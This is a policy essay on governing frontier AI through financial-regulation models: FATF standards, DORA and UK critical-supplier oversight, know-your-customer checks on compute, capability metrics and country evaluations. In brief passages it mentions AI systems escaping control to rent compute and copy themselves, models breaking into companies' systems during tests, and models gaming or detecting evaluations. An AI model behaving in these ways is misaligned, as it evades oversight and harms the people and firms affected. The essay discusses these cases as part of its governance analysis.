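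The Financial Stability Board's (FSB) draft practices for AI adoption offer a "menu" from which firms can choose according to their size and the importance of each use. The FSB said it does not intend to set an international standard. The final practices are also voluntary, which makes them weaker than the Basel capital rules, which members promise to adopt. They may still gain some force, because supervisors need a benchmark when they ask a bank how it manages AI. Skadden's *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) expects the practices to influence supervisors and advises firms to compare their own arrangements with them.

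The FSB took about four months to get from draft to final text, while the civil aviation body ICAO needs about two years for a new standard. The FSB had an easier task, because its members only had to agree on advice that no government must adopt. This makes the comparison less useful to advocates of a FATF-style body for AI, who could cite it as proof that financial institutions can move quickly.

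Critics of financial authorities' approach worry that many firms' AI systems may behave in the same way. Suppose that fifty asset managers use similar models, trained on similar data, to interpret the news. Each manager has tested its model and has a person supervising it. On a bad day, all fifty models recommend selling the same bonds and the price collapses, which leads the models to recommend selling more. No firm has departed from any of the 12 practices. Firms can't easily see the problem because they don't know what their competitors' models will do.

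Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann, economists who study financial crises, make a version of this argument in *AI financial crises* (2024). They think AI could calm markets or destabilise them, depending on the shock and on the objectives that firms give their systems. But they expect future crises to be more intense because AI reacts so quickly. In *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (January 2026), the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged British regulators to run stress tests designed for AI. A stress test of the whole market could reveal firms selling in unison, which a review of each firm would miss.

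The FSB recognised this problem in 2024, when it listed correlated market behaviour among the main ways in which AI might threaten financial stability. In its June draft, it found little evidence that anyone was letting generative AI trade entirely on its own, which is a reason for patience. Firms were, however, exploring agents that scan the news, generate trading signals and prepare orders. The critics are right that advice to individual firms is poorly suited to a risk that arises between them. The urgency of that risk depends on how soon firms let agents place the orders.

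### Reaching the companies that supply banks

Supervisors traditionally oversaw technology suppliers only through the banks that used them. A bank that outsources its computing remains responsible for it, so the supervisor asks the bank whether the supplier is reliable. This works badly when hundreds of banks use the same supplier, because each sees only its own contract and few have the bargaining power to demand more. Britain and the European Union have therefore given financial authorities direct powers over critical third parties, the suppliers on which many financial firms depend.

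In Britain, the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 lets the Treasury designate a supplier if a failure or disruption of its services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury first consults the financial regulators and gives the supplier a chance to respond. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority can make rules for a designated supplier's services to financial firms, demand information and investigate.

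The regulators' rules took effect in January 2025, but they apply to a company only once the Treasury has designated it. A designated company must map the people, technology and subcontractors behind its most important services to the financial sector. It must test whether it could keep those services running in a severe but plausible disruption, report serious incidents to the regulators and the affected firms, and send the regulators regular self-assessments. If it breaks the rules, the regulators can publicly censure it or restrict the services it provides to financial firms.

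The Treasury has been slow to use this power. It had not designated any companies when the Treasury Committee reported in January 2026, a year after the rules took effect. The committee called on it to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, uses financial firms' own records to identify critical digital suppliers. Every bank, insurer and other covered firm keeps a register of its contracts for digital services. The EU's three financial supervisory authorities (for banking, for insurance and pensions, and for securities markets) combine these registers to see which suppliers the sector relies on. To judge whether a supplier is critical, they consider how much damage its failure would do, how important its customers are, whether those customers use it for critical functions, and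 how hard it would be to replace. A supplier that they provisionally judge critical has six weeks to object.

One of the three authorities then becomes the supplier's lead overseer. It can request documents, inspect premises and recommend changes, for example to security or to the use of subcontractors. A supplier that refuses to cooperate with an information request or an inspection faces daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. The overseer cannot order a supplier to follow its recommendations, but the supplier must explain any refusal. As a last resort, national supervisors can require financial firms to suspend their use of the service or end their contracts. DORA also forbids EU financial firms to use a critical supplier from outside the EU unless the supplier sets up a subsidiary in the EU within a year of designation.

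The first EU list, published in November 2025, had 19 companies on it. They included the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, along with IBM, Oracle, SAP, Bloomberg and several telecoms and data-centre companies. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was on the list. Google also develops frontier AI, so the authorities oversee part of a frontier developer's corporate group, but they do so because banks use its cloud services.

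American supervisors have an older power of this kind. The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets federal bank regulators examine certain services that an outside company performs for a bank as if the bank performed them itself. This could be important for AI because many frontier developers are American. Like the British and European laws, however, the act covers only the services a company provides to banks.

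A bank might use Claude, Anthropic's model, to answer customers' questions and buy access to it through Amazon's cloud. DORA requires the bank to record the contract, check the subcontractors behind the service and, if the function is critical, plan how to leave the supplier. Amazon's lead overseer can ask how Amazon would keep the service running through an outage or a break-in. Nobody in this process decides whether Anthropic should have trained the model or released it to the public.

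Financial authorities could designate a frontier developer as a critical supplier in its own right if enough firms came to depend on it. DORA's definition of digital services is broad enough to cover access to a model over the internet. An important factor in the decision would be how hard the developer is to replace. The case for designation is stronger if a bank has built hundreds of agents around one model than if it can switch to another company's model within a day.

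Even then, the duties would concern continuity. A resilience supervisor wants the service to keep running, but a safety regulator that discovered a dangerous flaw might want the developer to switch the model off at once. A law written to keep services running gives little guidance on shutting them down for safety. Supervisors could reduce this conflict by making banks rehearse the sudden loss of a model, which would also make it easier for a government to order a withdrawal.

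These laws also don't cover the route that worries Bailey most, in which a criminal uses a frontier model to attack a bank. The criminal is not supplying the bank with anything, and the developer may have no contract with the financial sector. If the criminal runs a copy of a model whose weights are public, there may be no service for an overseer to inspect. Supervisors can make the bank and its cloud company harder to break into, which is worth doing whatever happens to AI policy. But to reduce the number of capable attackers, a government needs the kind of powers over developers that a common standard for AI companies would cover.

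### FATF and AI-assisted crime

Among the financial bodies, FATF does the work most closely related to AI misuse, and its ministers' concern about AI is fraud. Deepfakes (realistic fake images, voices or videos) directly threaten FATF's system because they undermine customer due diligence. If a fraudster can open an account with an invented face and a forged identity document, the bank's later checks will trace the money to a false identity.

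FATF's Recommendation 15 already calls on countries and financial firms to assess the money laundering and terrorist financing risks that new technologies create. Firms should do so before they launch a product or start using a technology. A bank that introduces identity checks by video, for instance, should first consider whether deepfakes can defeat them. FATF's assessors can then examine whether a country imposes this duty and whether its banks carry it out properly.

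AI also helps financial firms detect crime. The FSB's June draft describes firms using it to verify documents and find suspicious patterns in large numbers of transactions, and firms reported that their identity checks had become faster and more accurate. FATF has encouraged such uses since its 2021 report *Opportunities and Challenges of New Technologies for AML/CFT*. A bank that avoided AI might therefore be worse at catching criminals who use it.

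None of this obliges a developer to check its customers. The duties in FATF's standards fall on banks, cryptocurrency firms and certain other businesses that criminals use to move or hide money, such as casinos and estate agents. Selling access to a language model does not put a company in any of these groups. FATF could therefore rate a country highly even if that country let its frontier developers sell to anyone and release whatever they liked. FATF could extend its work on fraud without changing this. To cover developers, its members would have to widen its purpose well beyond illicit finance, or governments would have to give the task to another body.

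## What a common standard would require of governments and companies

Governments could write a standard for AI in the same form as FATF's 40 Recommendations. FATF adopted the current set in February 2012 (FATF 2012) and has updated it since, including in February 2025. The typical wording is that "countries should" do something or that firms "should be required" to, which leaves each state to impose the duty through its own law.

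Under FATF's first two Recommendations, each country should assess its own risks and get its agencies to work together. Fifteen more set out what banks and certain other businesses must do. The rest cover matters only a government can handle, such as criminal law, confiscation, supervision and help for foreign investigators. FATF accepts that countries with different legal systems cannot all take identical measures, so each country adapts the Recommendations to its circumstances.

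### From rule to daily practice

Recommendation 10, on customer due diligence, prohibits anonymous accounts. A bank must check a customer when it opens an account, handles a one-off transaction above $15,000 or €15,000, suspects a crime, or doubts what the customer told it earlier. It must verify the customer's identity from independent documents, find out who ultimately owns or controls the customer, ask what the account is for, and monitor whether transactions fit that purpose. If it can't do this, it must turn the customer away or close the account.

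Suppose a furniture importer opens an account and tells the bank to expect payments of about $50,000 a month to suppliers in Vietnam. The bank looks up the company in a public register and checks its owner's passport. Six months later, $2 million arrives from an unrelated firm and leaves the next day. The bank's software flags the payment because it doesn't fit the importer's stated business, and an employee investigates. If the employee finds reasonable grounds to suspect a crime, Recommendation 20 requires the bank to report promptly to the country's financial intelligence unit. The bank may not warn the importer. The law also protects employees who report in good faith, even if no crime took place. The bank must keep records detailed enough for investigators to reconstruct each payment.

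Under the risk-based approach in FATF's Recommendation 1, countries and firms put more effort into high-risk cases and may simplify the checks for low-risk ones. To serve a foreign head of state, a bank must get a senior manager's approval and establish where the customer's wealth came from. For a pensioner with a savings account, it may need to do little more than check the customer's identity. This flexibility lets the same standard apply in countries as different as Switzerland and Kenya, but it also means that a bank can follow the procedure and still misjudge the risk.

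### The AI counterparts

An AI standard in the same form might have five main parts.

| | What a government would do | What a company would do | Nearest FATF Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Regulator** | Give an authority the power to inspect, demand records and impose penalties | Register and open its records | 26, 27 and 35, on supervision and sanctions |
| **Testing** | Test the most capable models and decide whether release can go ahead | Hand over each such model before release | 15, on assessing new products before launch |
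| **Security** | Set levels of protection that rise with a model's capabilities | Protect model weights from thieves | 18, on internal controls |
| **Incidents** | Receive reports and warn others | Report serious incidents by a deadline | 20, on suspicious transactions |
| **Customers** | Require checks and receive reports | Identify large users of computing power and users of risky capabilities | 10, on customer due diligence |

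American state law already contains parts of such a standard. According to Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, laws in California, New York and Illinois broadly require frontier developers to publish a safety framework and risk assessments and to report serious incidents. Illinois also requires independent audits. Lehane, who runs global affairs at OpenAI, argues that the federal government should do the testing because states lack the experts and the access to classified systems. OpenAI would also benefit from having one regulator instead of fifty, but the point about classified information is sound, because a state laboratory can't easily judge whether a model's advice on building a weapon would work.

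Compulsory testing is central to Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), which the company's president, Brad Smith, presented in Washington on 8 December. According to Reuters' *Microsoft president urges mandatory safety testing for advanced AI* (2026), Smith wants Congress to let a federal agency impose safety standards the way the Food and Drug Administration vets drugs. Six leading AI companies had agreed in September to voluntary standards that President Trump called "morally binding", but Smith thinks voluntary measures are no longer enough and wants the government to be able to halt a release. Constantin's *Microsoft says 'AI is slipping beyond our control', seeks a safety law* (2026) reports that he wants the law passed in the first half of 2027. But KBY Technologies' *Microsoft AI Safety Can't Wait* cites a *Financial Times* report that the White House opposes regulating AI and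 that Trump would probably veto even a bipartisan bill.

A check before release comes too late for some dangers. The models that broke into outside companies' systems in 2026 did so during security tests, and a thief can steal a model before its developer has released it. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield proposes starting earlier. Developers would notify the government before a frontier training run, describe their security, report large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs, and share the results of safety tests. An international standard could begin with these four duties, since giving notice burdens a company much less than waiting for permission.

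Governments could adopt the five security levels that RAND has defined. Belfield reported in September 2024 that no company met the third level, at which a developer could probably stop cybercrime syndicates and disloyal employees. If the standard had required the fifth level for every model, every country with a frontier developer would have failed. Requiring a lower level at first, and raising it as models become more dangerous, would let assessors distinguish between countries.

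A bank reports its customers, but a developer filing an incident report often has to disclose its own mistake and has good reasons to keep quiet. Microsoft proposes requiring companies to report certain critical incidents and separately protecting those that share near misses and warning signs. According to KBY Technologies, the deadline is 72 hours after the company confirms the incident, so a company can delay its report by investigating slowly. Audits and whistleblower protection, which Lehane supports, would therefore matter more than they do in banking.

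### Customer checks for computing power

Most developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which could check their customers as banks check account holders. Microsoft suggested this in 2023, and *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) turned the suggestion into a detailed scheme for the United States. The scheme would apply only to customers who use as much computing power as it took to train a leading model of the day, such as GPT-4.

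A cloud company can measure this without looking at the customer's data, because it already bills by the chip and the hour. Suppose a customer rents 20,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Together they perform 8 × 10¹⁸ a second and would reach a threshold of 10²⁶ operations after about 145 days. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at points such as 50% and 80% of the threshold, which would come on about day 72 and day 116. If the customer reached the threshold without passing the checks, the cloud company would cut off access. The company would usually know about such a customer much sooner, because renting thousands of chips involves talking to its sales team first.

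The provider would ask the company for its address, its tax number, the names of its directors and proof that it exists. It would also ask for the name, birth date, nationality and home address of each beneficial owner, meaning anyone who controls the company or owns at least 25% of it. It would check the answers against government registers, and ask what the computing power is for and whether the customer plans to rent any of it to someone else. A footnote gives another reason for these checks, which has no parallel in banking. An AI system that had escaped control might try to rent computers to copy itself, and it could not do so if every customer had to be a genuine legal entity.

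The computing provider would report a customer to the government if the customer matched a high-risk profile. A customer could match it by appearing on an American sanctions or export-control list, having strong links to a country of concern, having unexplained funding, or requesting far more computing power than today's leading models needed. Egan and Heim also list customers from countries on FATF's black list, so a country's failure to control money laundering could make it harder for its companies to train AI.

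The reports would go to a new unit in the US Commerce Department, which would do for computing power roughly what a financial intelligence unit does for payments. The unit could order a provider to suspend a customer. This is an advantage over controls on chip sales, because a government can't recall an exported chip, but a cloud company can switch off access at any time.

A cloud company sees much less of what its customers do than a bank does. A bank knows the amount, sender and recipient of every payment. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer uses and how they are connected, which helps it guess whether the customer is training a model or running one. It doesn't normally know what the model is learning, and some cloud services make it technically impossible for the provider to look. A government can therefore use checks on cloud customers to learn who is training a large model,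 but finding out whether the model is dangerous still requires testing it.

### What the United States requires now

Egan and Heim noted in 2023 that American cloud companies had no duty to verify their customers' identities. President Trump had ordered the Commerce Department in January 2021 to write a rule requiring them to do so, as a defence against hackers. The rule the department proposed in January 2024 would also have made cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used for cyberattacks. In December 2026, Smith was still asking the government to make cloud companies screen their customers.

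The United States has adopted a narrower rule for customers from certain countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that since 19 November, companies have needed a licence to use advanced American chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to customers whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. In practice, the rule requires data centres to check who owns their customers, because they can't otherwise tell whether they need a licence. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

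The licensing rule treats a company's nationality as the measure of risk. A Chinese company may need a licence to train a harmless translation model, while an American or British company with a reckless safety record does not. Egan and Heim had advised against a blanket ban on Chinese customers, which they thought would encourage China to build its own chips and leave American officials knowing less about Chinese AI. They preferred refusing service above the threshold only to listed companies. The licensing rule stops short of a blanket ban but covers far more companies than their list would.

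Microsoft's December plan is closer to the anti-money-laundering model. Providers would check customers who want frontier-scale computing power or special access to a model's riskier capabilities, such as a security firm that needs a model to write working attack code. They would find out who ultimately controls the access, then watch for signs of misuse or evasion. Microsoft wants governments to agree on a common baseline, with shared triggers for closer checks and minimum rules on beneficial owners, monitoring and records. The plan is the clearest draft so far of what an AI version of Recommendation 10 might contain.

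Microsoft rents out computing power itself, and large companies can usually bear the cost of checks more easily than smaller competitors. Egan and Heim expected costs to be low because only a handful of customers would cross their threshold. They cite an estimate that financial firms worldwide, whose checks cover almost everyone, spent $274.1 billion on complying with financial crime rules in 2022. The costs of Microsoft's checks would come closer to those of banking as the checks covered more of a developer's ordinary customers.

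### Where the checks fail

A developer could stay under the threshold by splitting a training run among several cloud companies. Some American bank customers did something similar with cash, making several smaller transactions because banks must report those above $10,000 in a day. This practice, called structuring, is now a crime in itself. If a developer divided a training run of 10²⁶ operations equally among five cloud companies, each would see only 20% of the threshold, well short of the first warning. Splitting a training run is harder than splitting cash, because the chips have to exchange data constantly and work best side by side. But researchers are trying to make training work across distant sites, and every improvement would make this kind of evasion easier. The cloud companies could catch it by comparing customer lists, though Egan and Heim warn that American competition law may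 restrict this.

**Resellers and shell companies.** A cloud company may know its customer well but know nothing about the customer's customers. FATF's Recommendation 13 addresses a similar problem among banks by requiring a bank that holds an account for a foreign bank to assess that bank's controls. An AI standard could make cloud companies do the same with resellers, and according to KBY Technologies, Microsoft's checks would cover intermediaries. A duty on American cloud companies would not reach a reseller with its own data centre abroad. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) gives the example of Megaspeed, a data-centre company with an office in Singapore that is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips. The November rule tries to reach such firms through the chips, but a law in Singapore would be more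 direct, which is the best argument for an international standard on customer checks.

Shell companies can hide the real customer from any provider. In 2023 Egan and Heim hoped that a new American rule requiring companies to tell the Treasury who owns them would reduce the problem, but the Treasury exempted American companies from that rule in March 2025.

Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can download them, and the developer has no customers to check. The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026) reports Smith's answer that cloud companies could check the people who run these models on rented chips. This would help with the largest models, which need expensive hardware, but a threshold meant for training would miss almost all such use. A model performs about two operations per parameter (one of the numbers that make up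 its weights) for each token, or fragment of a word, it produces. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations to write ten million tokens, which is one fifty-millionth of a training threshold of 10²⁶ operations. To catch this use, a provider would have to check nearly every customer, and a criminal with a few suitable chips at home wouldn't need a provider.

A downloadable model can be reliably controlled only before its release. Constantin reports that Microsoft would exempt such models from government testing to spare small developers. KBY Technologies describes a narrower exemption, for downloadable models below the frontier. The difference is crucial because the broader exemption would also cover frontier models, whose release nobody could reverse. The narrower one would still free a university laboratory from rules it can't afford.

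Requiring AI developers to report suspicious customers could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a developer has 10 million customers, of whom 100 want help with a weapon. Its monitoring catches 90 of them and wrongly flags only one in every thousand innocent customers. It will still flag about 10,000 innocent people, or more than 100 for each real offender it catches. Many will be biologists and security researchers, whose legitimate questions look most like dangerous ones. If the law punishes companies for missed cases but not for needless reports, they will report every flagged customer to the regulator, which then has to find the 90. The problem hardly arises with customers for frontier-scale computing power, because there may be only a few dozen of them and officials could investigate each one. Checks on those customers are the part of the banking model that transfers best to AI.

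### The search for a number

The Basel Committee's capital rule has a feature that the proposals for AI lack, which is a number that supervisors everywhere can calculate. Under Basel III, a bank's top-quality capital, mostly shareholders' money, must equal at least 4.5% of its risk-weighted assets. Suppose that a bank holds $80 billion of company loans with a weight of 100%, $40 billion of mortgages with a weight of 50%, and $30 billion of government bonds with a weight of zero. Its risk-weighted assets are:

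$80 billion × 1 + $40 billion × 0.5 + $30 billion × 0 = $100 billion

Under Basel III, a bank with $100 billion of risk-weighted assets needs at least $4.5 billion of top-quality capital. If it has only $4 billion, it is $500 million short, and a supervisor in another country would reach the same answer from the same accounts. The requirement still depends partly on judgment, because people choose the weights, and banks that were allowed to estimate their own risks had an incentive to underestimate them. For this reason, Basel III added a cruder ratio that ignores the weights.

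The capital ratio compares a bank's protection against losses with the size of its risks. An AI equivalent would have to measure both how dangerous a model could be and how well its safeguards work. The three main candidates mostly measure the danger.

Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, is the easiest to measure. Belfield explains that it is appealing because governments can know how much computing power a company plans to use before training starts, whereas they often learn what the model can do only afterwards. However, better algorithms let developers achieve the same results with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold gradually lets more dangerous models through. Egan and Heim would have the government and industry review the threshold regularly. They also acknowledge that some specialised models have already raised concerns about biological and chemical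 weapons despite using much less computing power. Compute is therefore a poor measure of whether a model is safe, though it is a reasonable way to decide which companies need a closer look.

Test results come closer to what governments want to know. Testers can check whether a model finds unknown software flaws and measure its safeguards, for instance by recording how many hours experts need to get past them. But a test becomes useless once every new model passes it, and developers can train their models to do well on it. A model may also behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. Two countries can compare results only if they use the same methods, so Microsoft wants governments to agree on test specifications and on who is qualified to apply them.

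The third candidate is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A tester gives the model a text it has not seen and, for each token, notes the probability *p* that the model gave to the one that actually came next. For a text of *N* tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*)

If a model gives every correct token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as though it were always guessing among eight equally likely options. A better model that gives each correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, so lower is better. Measuring perplexity takes little compute and doesn't require exam questions, which can become too easy as models improve.

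On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that they suggested using perplexity as the measure, which was the idea of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), publishing Anthropic's own figures and offering to collaborate. He argued, however, that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that using it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

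In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a model for completing tasks, such as repairing a program. This can make the model far more useful, and more dangerous, without making it any better at predicting ordinary text. A developer close to a perplexity limit could stop improving its model's predictions and put the money into reinforcement learning instead. Kaplan's objection is convincing against using perplexity as the only measure, but weaker against using it as one warning sign among several, especially if an outside body chose the test text and kept it secret.

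None of the candidate measures can serve the same purpose as Basel's 4.5% capital ratio, but governments could use them together. They could use compute to decide which models need testing, and the test results to decide which safeguards each model needs. A sudden improvement in perplexity could trigger an early review. Such a system would depend more on judgement than Basel's, and two honest regulators might reach different conclusions about the same model.

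### Outcomes or detailed rules

Without a single number to set as the standard, the drafters have to choose between specifying results and prescribing steps. Wagman, who wants criteria for results, is right that a prescribed test may be out of date within months. Companies subject to detailed rules are also tempted to do only what the text requires. But an inspector can check whether a company has followed detailed rules, an advantage Wagman underrates. A rule that developers must "prevent catastrophic misuse" gives a company little guidance on what to do, and the regulator learns that the company has broken it only after the catastrophe.

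Whether the standard should prescribe a method or a result depends on the subject. Methods for verifying who owns a company change slowly, and banks have decades of experience with them, so the rules on customer checks can be specific. Deadlines for incident reports can be specific too. Methods for making a model refuse dangerous requests change constantly, so for these the standard should name a result that testers can observe before any harm occurs. For example, it could require that a team of independent experts be unable to get usable instructions for a biological weapon from the model within a fixed number of hours. The developer could use any method that achieved this result.

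Precise rules also need a regulator willing to enforce them. From 1972, the law required American banks to report large cash transactions, but regulators did not enforce it and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply only after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985, as Egan and Heim recount.

An AI body could keep its standard both stable and up to date by organizing it as FATF does. FATF's Recommendations state the main duties briefly, and its Interpretive Notes, which are also part of the standard, supply details and thresholds. Its guidance and best-practice papers contain practical advice that countries need not follow. An AI body could put the duty to test models in its main text and the required tests in notes that a technical committee revised every few months. Governments would have to trust that committee a great deal, because a change to a single test could determine whether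 one of their companies could release its next model.

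## How countries' compliance would be checked

A government that adopts a common AI standard will want to know whether other governments are keeping to it. Governments' own reports are poor evidence because every government has reasons to describe its work favorably. FATF therefore sends outside assessors to read a country's laws and question the people who apply them, and then publishes their findings. Its latest evaluation of Austria, for example, found that the country's laws were much better than its results.

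### Austria's evaluation

FATF now evaluates countries in a six-year cycle, giving priority to those with old reviews, high risks and important financial sectors (FATF, 2022). Earlier rounds lasted ten years on average (FATF, *The 2022 and 2013 Methodologies for Assessing Technical Compliance*, 2022).

Under the October 2024 version of FATF's procedures, a review begins with a questionnaire, which the country fills in at least seven months before the assessors visit. The country lists the laws it has changed since its last review and explains which risks it considers most serious. Other governments can tell the assessors how well the country cooperates with them, and the country sees their comments and may reply.

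The team usually has five or six assessors, with at least one specialist each in law, finance and law enforcement. Most come from the governments of other FATF members, though the International Monetary Fund (IMF) led Austria's evaluation. Before visiting the country, the assessors analyse its laws and send it two drafts of the analysis, the second with provisional ratings. The country sends them evidence of results, such as statistics and case studies.

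The assessors visited Austria from 16 June to 2 July 2025, according to the IMF's *Austria* (2026). A typical visit includes nine or ten days of meetings with officials and private firms. The assessors can ask to see a bank's staff without a government official in the room, since a banker may not want to criticise a supervisor who is listening. They count only laws in force by the end of the visit, so a country gets no credit for a bill still in parliament.

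At least 29 weeks pass between the visit and the plenary debate. The country comments on two drafts of the full report, and three reviewers from other countries or international bodies check that the assessors have interpreted the standard correctly. The reviewers can't change the report themselves. The assessors then meet the country's officials to settle as many disputes as they can. The draft then goes to all members, who usually debate around five of the remaining issues. The FATF adopted Austria's report in February 2026 and published it on 30 April, after another check for quality and consistency (FATF, 2026).

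These rounds of comment help catch mistakes, but they also give a country many chances to argue for a better rating. The governments in the plenary know they will be assessed too, which gives them a reason to be lenient, but also to object when another country gets easier treatment than they did.

### Ratings for laws and ratings for results

A country receives 51 ratings, including one for technical compliance with each of the 40 Recommendations. FATF (2026) rates a country "compliant" if it meets the Recommendation, "largely compliant" if its shortcomings are minor, "partially compliant" if they are moderate and "non-compliant" if they are major.

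The other 11 ratings are for effectiveness, and each concerns a result that a good system should produce, called an Immediate Outcome. A "high" rating means that the country needs only minor improvements, "substantial" means moderate ones, "moderate" means major ones, and "low" means fundamental ones.

| Immediate Outcome | Austria's rating in 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1. Authorities understand the risks and coordinate their response | Moderate |
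| 2. Cooperation with other countries helps to catch criminals and find their assets | Moderate |
| 3. Banks and crypto firms take precautions, under proper supervision | Substantial |
| 4. Other businesses at risk, such as casinos and law firms, do the same | Moderate |
| 5. Criminals cannot hide behind companies and trusts | High |
| 6. Investigators make good use of financial intelligence | Moderate |
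| 7. The authorities investigate, prosecute and punish money laundering | Moderate |
| 8. The state confiscates the proceeds of crime | Moderate |
| 9. The authorities investigate, prosecute and punish terrorist financing | Substantial |
| 10. Terrorists cannot raise or move money, or abuse charities | Moderate |
| 11. People involved in weapons proliferation cannot raise or move money | Moderate |

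Austria did far better on its laws. According to FATF's *Austria's measures to counter money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing* (2026), it was compliant with 14 Recommendations, largely compliant with 25 and partially compliant with one. A country can do well on one scale and badly on the other. For example, Austria is largely compliant with the Recommendation on financial intelligence units, but its own unit has too few resources and limited control over its budget and hiring. The assessors also found that Austrian authorities interpret the crime of money laundering narrowly and bring few cases.

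By 26 May 2026, FATF and its regional counterparts had rated seven countries under the current methodology. Of the 77 effectiveness ratings, six were high, 37 substantial, 34 moderate and none low, which is the bottom of the scale. The assessors did distinguish between countries, giving Latvia five of the six high ratings.

Austria now has three years to complete a list of priority actions, such as giving the intelligence unit enough resources, and must report back to FATF. If a country misses this deadline, FATF may raise its concerns in public, and the worst cases can end up on the grey or black list. Austria was also under closer monitoring after its 2016 evaluation. FATF's *Austria’s progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering and terrorist financing* (2018) records that its progress over the next two years led FATF to re-rate it on two more Recommendations. But Reuters'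 *Austria falling short in fight against money laundering, says global watchdog* (2026) reports that the country still falls short in investigating and prosecuting money laundering. Recruiting investigators and changing how prosecutors work takes much longer than amending a law, which a parliament can do in months.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) contains the most detailed plan for applying this kind of review to AI. It proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO), which would develop minimum standards with national regulators and AI companies. Each country would write the standards into its own law and license its own developers and data centres. The IAIO would certify a country if it had adopted the rules and could reliably enforce them, and members would restrict their trade in AI with uncertified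 countries. The plan leaves out military AI, on which Trager and colleagues expect slower progress.

Civil aviation already works in much this way. The UN agency ICAO audits a country's system for overseeing airlines, airports and air traffic control, rather than inspecting each airline, and publishes how far the country complies with its standards. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country's oversight falls short of these standards, it can bar that country's airlines from the United States. ICAO also helps countries improve. After a 2016 audit found a serious safety concern in Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train staff.

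The International Maritime Organization (IMO) audits governments in a similar way. If a country fails to apply the IMO's rules, ports elsewhere may delay its ships or turn them away. The IMO cannot impose these penalties itself, but port authorities use its audit findings.

Trager and colleagues point out that civil aviation had 41 accidents in 1944, the year governments founded ICAO, and 23 in 2019, despite a many-thousandfold increase in passengers. This decline is weak evidence that auditing governments works, because ICAO began its audits only in the 1990s and aircraft also became much safer over those decades. Trager and colleagues also report that 76% of countries complied with FATF's Recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. That figure measures countries' laws, which, as Austria shows, can be good without producing good results.

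The main reason given for not having international inspectors examine companies is secrecy. To test a frontier model thoroughly, inspectors may need to see how it works inside and how the developer trained it. International staff could take that knowledge home to a rival country, and hackers could steal the inspectors' files. Historians believe that some governments used the nuclear agency, the IAEA, to learn technical secrets. Under the IAIO plan, a national regulator would see a developer's secrets and pass on only what the international assessors needed. The regulator could also act on a violation faster than an international body.

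The drawback is that a government may be lenient with a company it regards as a national asset. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared the agency's inspections to those of a lift company, and said that a sign from the building's owner might not be as credible. Under the IAIO plan, governments would inspect their own companies, and an outsider would check how well they did it. The outsider could identify an incompetent regulator fairly easily, but would find it harder to catch a competent one that chose to overlook a problem.

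Trager and colleagues would let the IAIO inspect companies directly when a government asked it to, which would help smaller countries that can't afford a specialised regulator. But it would do little about leniency, because the countries with the leading developers would be the least likely to invite foreign inspectors.

The plan's pass mark is also a problem. FATF gives each country many separate ratings, whereas a certificate is a single yes or no. Trager and colleagues would certify countries that "achieve and maintain full compliance" with the standard, but none of the seven countries rated under FATF's current methodology would pass that test. A workable AI body would need a lower pass mark, and perhaps temporary certificates for countries correcting specific faults. Wherever the body set the pass mark, governments just below it would press the assessors much harder than Austria had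 reason to.

### A law without testers

Suppose a country has one frontier developer and a good AI law. The developer must hand over each new model before release, and the regulator can inspect the company, fine it or block the release. But the regulator employs 20 lawyers and nobody who can test a model. When a new model arrives, the lawyers check that the developer's own safety report covers every topic the law lists, then approve the release.

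Assessors who only read the law would be impressed. On a visit, they would ask for the files on the last three approvals, and ask the developer's staff in private what the regulator had wanted to know. Their ratings might look like this:

| Subject | The law | Technical compliance | What the assessors find | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Testing** | The regulator can test any model and block its release | Compliant | It approved three models on the developer's word | Low |
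| **Incidents** | The developer must report within days, but the law does not protect whistleblowers | Largely compliant | The regulator received two reports and investigated one | Moderate |
| **Security** | The developer must protect its model weights | Compliant | The regulator hired a security firm, which found two faults, and the developer fixed them | Substantial |

Scores on the two scales differ most on testing, where the regulator lacks the skills its work depends on. The country would need to hire testers, borrow them from another country or ask the international body to do the tests, because amending the law would not supply those skills.

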